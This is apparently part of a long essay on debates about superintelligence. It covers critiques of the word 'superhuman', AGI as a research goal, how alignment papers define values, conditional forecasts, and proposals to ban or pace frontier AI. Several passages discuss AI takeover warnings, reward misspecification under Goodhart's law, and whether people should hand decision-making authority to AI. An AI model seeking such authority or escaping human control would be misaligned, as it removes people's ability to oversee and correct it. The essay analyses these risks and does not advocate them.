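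The conceptual objection is correct, but it does little to weaken the claim that AI will surpass people, which is only about cognitive tasks. It is a better objection to the word "superhuman". Vallor agrees with Bengio that powerful AI can be dangerous and urgently needs governing, but points out that Bengio could argue for this without the word. We need a concept of very capable AI to discuss dangerous abilities, but "AI that outperforms people at most tasks" would work as well as "superhuman AI".

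Vallor's description of AI has held up less well than her description of people. She told Nautilus that these machines only recirculate the patterns in human work with "slight statistical variations". That is hard to reconcile with the famous open problems in mathematics that AI solved in 2026. But those results don't show that the AI experienced anything, so they don't count against her claim about inner experience.

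### Does the comparison devalue people?

Vallor's evidence for the ethical charge is mostly anecdotal. When she explains in a talk that AI doesn't think, someone in the audience usually replies that people don't either, and that they only produce the words others expect. The leader of an AGI project once told her she must be bad at maths, after she said that justice has no mathematical solution because people's conflicting values can't be measured on a single scale.

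Vallor also sees a precedent in the industrial age, when employers treated workers as machines to discard once their output fell. Labour and human rights movements resisted by insisting on other standards, such as dignity and respect. She fears that AI will weaken those standards because it produces language and images, which people use to express what matters to them.

Experiments partly support her view, but not quite for the reason she gives. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes three studies. In one, people who saw robots display emotional behaviour, such as dancing, were more willing to support inhumane practices, including replacing workers' meals with shakes and housing them in capsule dormitories. In another, people who encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating their employees. The researchers suggest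 that people start to see the machine as having something like a human mind, and then see real people as more like machines.

In the third study, robots with extreme abilities unlike any person's led participants to see real people as *more* human. The harm was also smaller when people credited the machines only with high cognitive ability. These results suggest that machines lower our view of people by resembling them rather than outperforming them. If so, a chatbot that seems to sympathise with its users may do more damage than a headline about superhuman mathematics. The studies varied the machines' abilities, not the words used to describe them, so they are only indirect evidence about the word "superhuman".

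Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute are working on a more direct test of everyday use. They plan to follow users of language models over several months to see whether other people come to seem less capable and less valuable to them next to a model that is knowledgeable, efficient and good at responding to emotion.

The Catholic Church makes a related argument on religious grounds. Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. In a passage that LaPresse (2026) quotes, he warns that "new forms of dehumanisation" may overshadow human dignity in the age of AI, and calls it an urgent duty to "remain profoundly human". He writes that no machine will ever replace the splendour of humanity, and that true progress begins with openness to others and an intelligence "willing to listen".

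The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), an earlier note on artificial and human intelligence, presents intelligence as an essential part of how God created people in his image. According to the extract in the Inquirer's *The Church and AI*, it denies that human intelligence is mainly about completing functional tasks. It warns that if we treat human and artificial intelligence as too close to equivalent, we may start to value people by the work they can do, when a person's worth doesn't depend on particular skills.

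This is a stronger defence of human worth than Vallor's, which relies partly on what AI lacks and would be weakened if a machine acquired feelings. If people's worth doesn't depend on their abilities, no machine can reduce it by being more able. People don't have to be religious to accept this. Most think that someone with severe brain damage has the same right to life as a Nobel laureate, although the laureate is more able in almost every way.

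On this view, comparing AI with people is harmless, but it is a mistake to conclude that people matter less. The ethical criticism is still useful as a warning, because people do make that mistake. A government that valued its citizens by their output could decide, once AI produced more than they did, that it no longer needed to spend much on their health or education.

### The case against AGI as a research goal

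Critics also say the capability framing affects what researchers try to build. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) identify six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. Four of them are a false impression that researchers agree on what AGI is, poor experiments built on vague concepts, using "generality" to put off deciding what a tool is for, and excluding affected communities and other disciplines.

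The remaining two concern values more directly. Researchers "presume value-neutrality" when they treat a goal that depends on political, social or ethical choices as purely technical. One example in the paper is Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence. Its definition doesn't refer to values, but its ranking depends on a choice to give simpler environments more weight.

The other trap is the "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead researchers to adopt a goal without good justification. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's economic definition of AGI as an example. They also cite reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An AI could pass that test by selling addictive entertainment but might not pass it by curing a disease that mainly affects very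 poor people.

This complicates the claim that capability is value-neutral, because nobody can be neutral about which tasks to count. If one AI is better at programming and another at caring for the elderly, we can't say which is closer to AGI without deciding how much each kind of work matters. Bengio's definition is neutral about a machine's goals, which is all he needs to discuss danger.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers choose specific goals, pursue many of them, and let more people help choose them. Researchers would replace "build AGI" with goals that anyone could check, such as reducing the number of sepsis cases that hospitals miss.

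They also consider the reply that better definitions of AGI would solve the problem. A 2023 proposal, for instance, would grade AI by levels, as engineers grade self-driving cars, and tie each level to specific risks. They admit they can't rule this out, but give three reasons against it. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because it gives the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. Second, the term is so hyped that careful definitions won't fix it. Third, people who pursue AGI tend to focus on the technology and forget to ask whether it meets anyone's needs.

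The case has two weaknesses. First, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't measure whether research aimed at AGI does less good than research aimed at specific problems. Since they wrote, general-purpose models have proved major theorems and done research calculations in many areas of physics, so the pursuit of generality has produced more than hype. We still don't know whether the same money would have done more good elsewhere. Second, they suggest that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is vague, because people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as about AGI.

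### What do alignment researchers mean by "values"?

The obvious reply to the practical charge is that people who expect superintelligence made human values their central problem. Nick Bostrom argued that the outcome would depend on a machine's goals, and the field of AI alignment now tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. Bengio explains why this is hard. Societies have tried for centuries to write their values into law, and companies still find loopholes. A reward that seems to measure what we want often stops doing so once a system tries to maximise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. He expects even a slight mismatch between the reward and what we want to matter more as AI becomes more powerful.

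However, a review published in August 2026 suggests that many alignment researchers say little about what values are. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, began with four influential papers and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the review's authors read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. The table shows some of the results and how often the two readers agreed:

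| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Does not say which group's values it means | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Treats preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Describes values only "thinly", without social context | 66% | 53% |
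| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

Utility maximisation means choosing the option that scores highest on a single scale. In a typical experiment, a model writes two answers, a person or another AI picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like it.

People's preferences can differ from their values. Someone trying to give up smoking may prefer a cigarette now while valuing his health more, and a rater may choose the more flattering of two answers even though she values honesty. Smart and colleagues also worry about what they call "alignment without humans", in which researchers increasingly replace human raters with AI because people are slow and expensive.

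The way they chose the papers probably explains part of the result. All four starting papers are about training AI on human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. The share in alignment research as a whole may be much lower than 82%. The sample also ends in 2024, so it doesn't include the 2026 work on moral competence by Julia Haas and others.

Some of the figures are also unreliable. The readers agreed only about half the time on whether a paper described values thinly or treated them as unchanging. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but they would have agreed about 67% of the time if each had answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average only 70%, perhaps because the readers later settled some disagreements.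 Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are hard to answer with a simple choice, and they don't claim that the sample is complete.

A paper can also leave values undefined for good reasons. One of the four starting papers, from 2022, stated that its method aligned a model with the preferences of its raters and researchers, not with "human values" in general. Another paper in the sample assumed that researchers could align a superhuman AI well enough to prevent catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions. This assumption is plausible because people with very different values can agree that they don't want to die. It is less helpful for an AI that advises on schools or pensions, where the difficulty is that people disagree about values.

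A narrower version of the practical criticism therefore holds. Researchers haven't forgotten human values, but many work with whatever they can measure and leave open whose values it represents. The review doesn't show that the capability framing caused this. The framing and the practice may both exist because people find it easier to improve a number than to argue about what it should measure.

### Forecasts of relationships and happiness

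Some forecasters do ask about the things these critics care about. In Wave 8 of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would affect people's abilities over the next 20 years. Most experts expected people to become better at solving problems (72.7%) and making difficult decisions (58.3%), but worse at forming meaningful relationships (68.4%). The public was almost as pessimistic about relationships (66.7%), while superforecasters were nearly evenly split, with 50.9% expecting a decline.

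The public disagreed with the experts about AI's effect on decision-making. Only 36.9% thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, and 39% thought it would make them worse. Most of the experts expected AI's overall effect to be positive, so many must have expected both this and harm to friendships. A person can reasonably hold both views, but a single question about whether AI will be good or bad doesn't show that trade-off.

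*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports what the Forecasting Research Institute found when it asked about happiness two months later. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if it is slow. Expected deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 are 500,000 in the rapid case and 1.65 million in the slow one. But forecasters expect little change in life satisfaction. The world average was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI improves.

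Many respondents reasoned that the average had barely moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. That supports the forecast, but it may also mean that the scale misses changes that matter. If people judge their lives against what they have come to expect, a much healthier population could report the same satisfaction as before.

Other experts have been gloomier about well-being. For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), the Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 301 technology experts on how AI would change human abilities and behaviour, including empathy, moral judgment and people's sense of purpose. On mental well-being, 45% expected more negative than positive change by 2035, and 14% expected the reverse. The respondents weren't a random sample, so the percentages don't represent experts in general.

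Like the capability tests that critics dislike, these questions require someone to choose a measure, in this case of a meaningful relationship. Counting close friends would miss how much the friends care about each other, and asking people whether they feel lonely would miss those who have stopped minding their isolation. But we could still learn something from an imperfect forecast of friendship that we can't learn from a date for superintelligence. An AI companion that is a much worse friend than a person could still leave people with fewer friends, because it is always available and never needs anything in return.

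## Do the forecasts leave out human choice?

The date of superintelligence depends partly on human decisions, including how much companies spend on AI research and whether governments restrict it. People would have to choose a pause, whereas slow diffusion can delay AI's effects without anyone choosing it. Some forecasters allow for such choices by attaching a condition to their dates, but readers can easily miss it.

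### Dates with a condition

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters concede that they had been unclear about this. Their documentation implied that the dates allowed for possible government intervention, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. They decided that a conditional date would be more informative than a guess at how likely a slowdown is.

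A conditional forecast is misleading when it is reported without its condition. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2027 if nobody slows it down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. She thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown. Her overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%. A newspaper that reports only the 60% makes it sound as if she expects AI to take over AI research by the end of 2027, when she thinks it probably won't happen by then.

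The forecasters themselves sometimes omit the condition that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but they titled the post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They also used the post to call for a pause, so they hope the condition will not hold.

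Journalists have dropped other qualifications. In January 2026 the group published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct articles in the Guardian and elsewhere. One mistake was to imply that the forecasters had been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. They had considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 15%, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that AGI arrives in another year or never.

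The condition also makes forecasts harder to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would exist, so panelists could allow for regulation or war. Part of the gap between the panel's dates and the AI Futures Project's may therefore come from different assumptions about politics rather than technology.

If a substantial slowdown happens, nobody will be able to tell whether the conditional date was right. The forecasters could reduce this problem by stating in advance how long a delay counts as substantial.

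### Who benefits from talk of inevitability?

James O’Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that many predictions of superintelligence are "politics masked as predictions". He mainly criticizes people such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who warn about very powerful AI while racing to build it.

If people assume superintelligence is coming anyway, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only who should be in charge. AI companies can then present themselves as the responsible guardians, who need enormous investment and little regulation. O'Sullivan thinks the usual forecast of five to 20 years suits these companies because it is near enough to justify spending money now but far enough away to put off accountability.

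He also argues that the subject draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Software directs warehouse workers' movements and can dismiss those who fall behind, and content moderators suffer trauma from the material they view to train AI. Governments could deal with these problems without knowing when superintelligence will arrive. O'Sullivan wants workers and citizens to have real authority over how organisations use AI. He says people can decide whether the police should use AI to predict crime without understanding its mathematics, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

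A prediction can benefit the person who makes it and still be correct, as when an umbrella seller forecasts rain. O'Sullivan's point about convenient dates has also become weaker, because several company leaders now give dates only two or three years away and will soon have to explain themselves if they are wrong.

His objection to inevitability is stronger. Evidence that companies will be able to build superintelligence doesn't show that nobody can stop them, but some people in the industry seem to believe both. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who described superintelligence as something "we cannot stop at this point". The employee expected it to rule over people permanently, though he didn't want that.

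Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on a lecture he gave at Harvard, discusses the same attitude. Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, but he was speaking for himself. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share an intuition that AI will inevitably replace humans as the driving force in society, not a belief that this would be good. He urged his audience to reject that intuition.

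### Forecasts meant to prompt restraint

O'Sullivan's account fits company leaders better than it fits many independent forecasters, who publish early dates because they want people to slow down. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote two endings for their scenario *AI 2027*, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. They said they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending either ending, but they also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future.

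The AI Futures Project has since published proposals for restraint, including *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and ideas for American regulation in August. Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Mowshowitz reports that in November the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano likewise paired a warning that AI could take over within six to 12 months with a call for a pause.

People may use a forecast in ways the forecaster didn't intend. A forecaster who wants a pause has no obvious reason to make superintelligence sound unstoppable, but an investor who reads that AI will soon do all AI research may see an opportunity, even if the forecaster considers it dangerous.

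### Can a forecast make itself come true?

O'Sullivan describes several ways a forecast could help cause what it predicts. Investors put money into AI because AGI seems near, researchers join AI companies because they expect the future to be made there, and governments avoid regulation that might hold back their own companies. Other kinds of AI research then lose money and talent.

Suppose some ability requires a thousand times as much computing power as the largest training run so far. If the computing power used in the largest run keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, as it has since 2010, companies will reach that level in about 4.6 years. If investors lose faith and growth falls to twofold a year, it will take about ten. Investors' confidence could therefore bring the date forward by more than five years, but only if more computing power is enough to produce the ability.

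Rivalry could have a similar effect. If American and Chinese officials both believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the other, each has a reason to hurry, even if both would prefer to go slowly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says one reason not to pause is the danger that authoritarian states will build AI first.

The evidence that this happens is mostly testimony. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who considers betting on AGI the best predictor of an organisation's success in recent decades. The employee adds that organisations end up trying to bring AGI about faster, whatever their original goal. But those organisations may have succeeded because AI improved, rather than because people believed it would. Investors can also see that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, so we can't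 attribute their investment to forecasts alone.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting an outcome doesn't make it much more likely. The predictions of the 1950s and 1960s attracted researchers and money to AI, but human-level machines didn't follow. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI projects, but the scenario's fame doesn't appear to have led China to do so.

People can also act on a forecast and prevent what it predicts. If a town builds a flood wall because an engineer predicts a flood, the streets stay dry. Anthropic has started to slow down slightly because of warnings about self-improving AI. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced this. One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't suggest that investors insist on maximum speed.

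Expectations therefore plausibly affect when superintelligence arrives by changing how hard people try to build it. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and forecasts that prompt caution delay its arrival.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

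The statement makes safety and consent separate requirements, so the public could refuse superintelligence even if every scientist thought it was safe. But the statement does not specify who would judge the consensus, how much support would be enough, or how anyone would enforce the ban in a country that rejected it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

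The magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would make today's AI illegal. If such a law bans only AI that beats people at virtually all cognitive tasks, regulators may not know that a system is illegal until someone has built and tested it. Banning systems that show warning signs instead may cover useful ones that would never become superintelligent.

### Proposals to slow AI down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. This is a more modest request than a ban, because governments would gain a way to slow the research without committing to use it. The tools would therefore achieve nothing unless governments later agreed on when to use them.

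In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under these principles, companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

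He also proposed requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve their next models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much these measures would delay AI:

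| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |

The estimates for the longer wait assume it applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The delays grow because each new model starts helping with research later than it otherwise would. Postponing one training run has less effect because the company's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay from postponing one run, and that all the estimates for the waiting period are very uncertain.

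If these figures are roughly right, Amodei's plan would barely change a forecast for the end of the decade. It could still matter to people who have to prepare for the change, and a regulator could extend the waiting period.

Some critics think the plan is too weak, while others think it comes from the wrong person. Lifland supports the evaluators and the risk assessments but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause followed by an international agreement. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. He would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on judgments about whether each model is safe.

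Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that people can build AI safely and that a delay would also do harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would cure such diseases, a pause would mean that some people die who could otherwise have lived. Lifland answers that a delay of a few years is worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe that might kill everyone.

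In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei set the terms at all. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He also argues that no AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. His objection is a good reason for public bodies to decide the pace, but it doesn't show that a waiting period is a bad rule, since a government could adopt Amodei's proposal without letting his company administer it.

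### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

If people choose to build superintelligence, they still have to choose which decisions to leave to it. AI companies argued about this publicly in November 2026. Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision*, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. Her sources said some employees agree that people will hand over authority, and in many cases should.

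The argument for handing decisions to AI often starts with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, people who insist on driving put others at risk needlessly. If AI becomes better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide could seem just as wrong.

Mills quoted several of Amodei's earlier remarks. Amodei had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. In 2024, he had said that AI systems might lead scientific research and give orders to people, and in an essay that year he imagined AI distributing economic resources by rules that could come from human values. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions than AI.

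Leaders of rival companies had already criticised the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposed, from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He compared AI rule to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He thought that automating tasks further would often save lives, but that companies might have to slow or stop automation to limit job losses or keep control of self-improving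 AI. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, the blogger Connor Williams (2026) thinks support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. But Mowshowitz finds the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements.

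Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject handing society over to AI, and their companies all sell AI that does more and more work by itself. Mowshowitz thinks that none of them has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that the only real alternative to a handover is not to build it.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful but hard to apply. Suppose a government agency uses AI to assess disability claims. Each assessment is a task, and officials can overrule it. If the AI is nearly always right about the medical facts, the officials may stop checking. After a few years, the AI's way of handling borderline cases will determine who counts as disabled, although nobody voted to let it make that policy.

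The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They might then still have the formal right to decide but not know enough to use it.

The comparison with self-driving cars works only where people agree on the goal. Almost everyone wants fewer road deaths, but people disagree about how generous disability benefits should be, and greater skill wouldn't give an AI the right to decide for them. So even if AI does come to make better decisions than people, as forecast, it doesn't follow that people should let it decide.

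### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Suleyman had already proposed his own answer to the problem of control in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), which was very advanced AI that always serves people and humanity. It would have limits on its autonomy and would tend to specialise in particular problems. His examples were medical diagnosis, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone.

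Unlike Good's and Bostrom's definitions, Suleyman's includes whom superintelligence is for. This partly answers the complaint that defining superintelligence by capability neglects human values. His definition also describes something a company could choose to build, whereas most forecasts describe something that will arrive.

Including a good purpose in the definition doesn't make a good result more likely. Forecasters still need a term that covers harmful systems, as Bengio's definition of superhuman AI does.

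The larger difficulty is that "people and humanity" do not have a single set of purposes. This matters little in medical diagnosis, because patients, doctors and hospitals all want the diagnosis to be correct, but it matters much more for an AI companion. A lonely man may want to talk to it all evening, his sister may want it to encourage him to go out, and Microsoft may earn more if he keeps talking. Doing what he asks and sending him to see his friends would serve him in different senses.

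Limits on autonomy don't resolve this, because someone has to set them and decide which requests the companion should refuse. Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* and Suleyman's essay both put people first, but a priest and a software company could set those limits very differently. Legislators, regulators or the citizens' assemblies that O'Sullivan favours could decide instead, but where they don't, Microsoft will choose for its own users.
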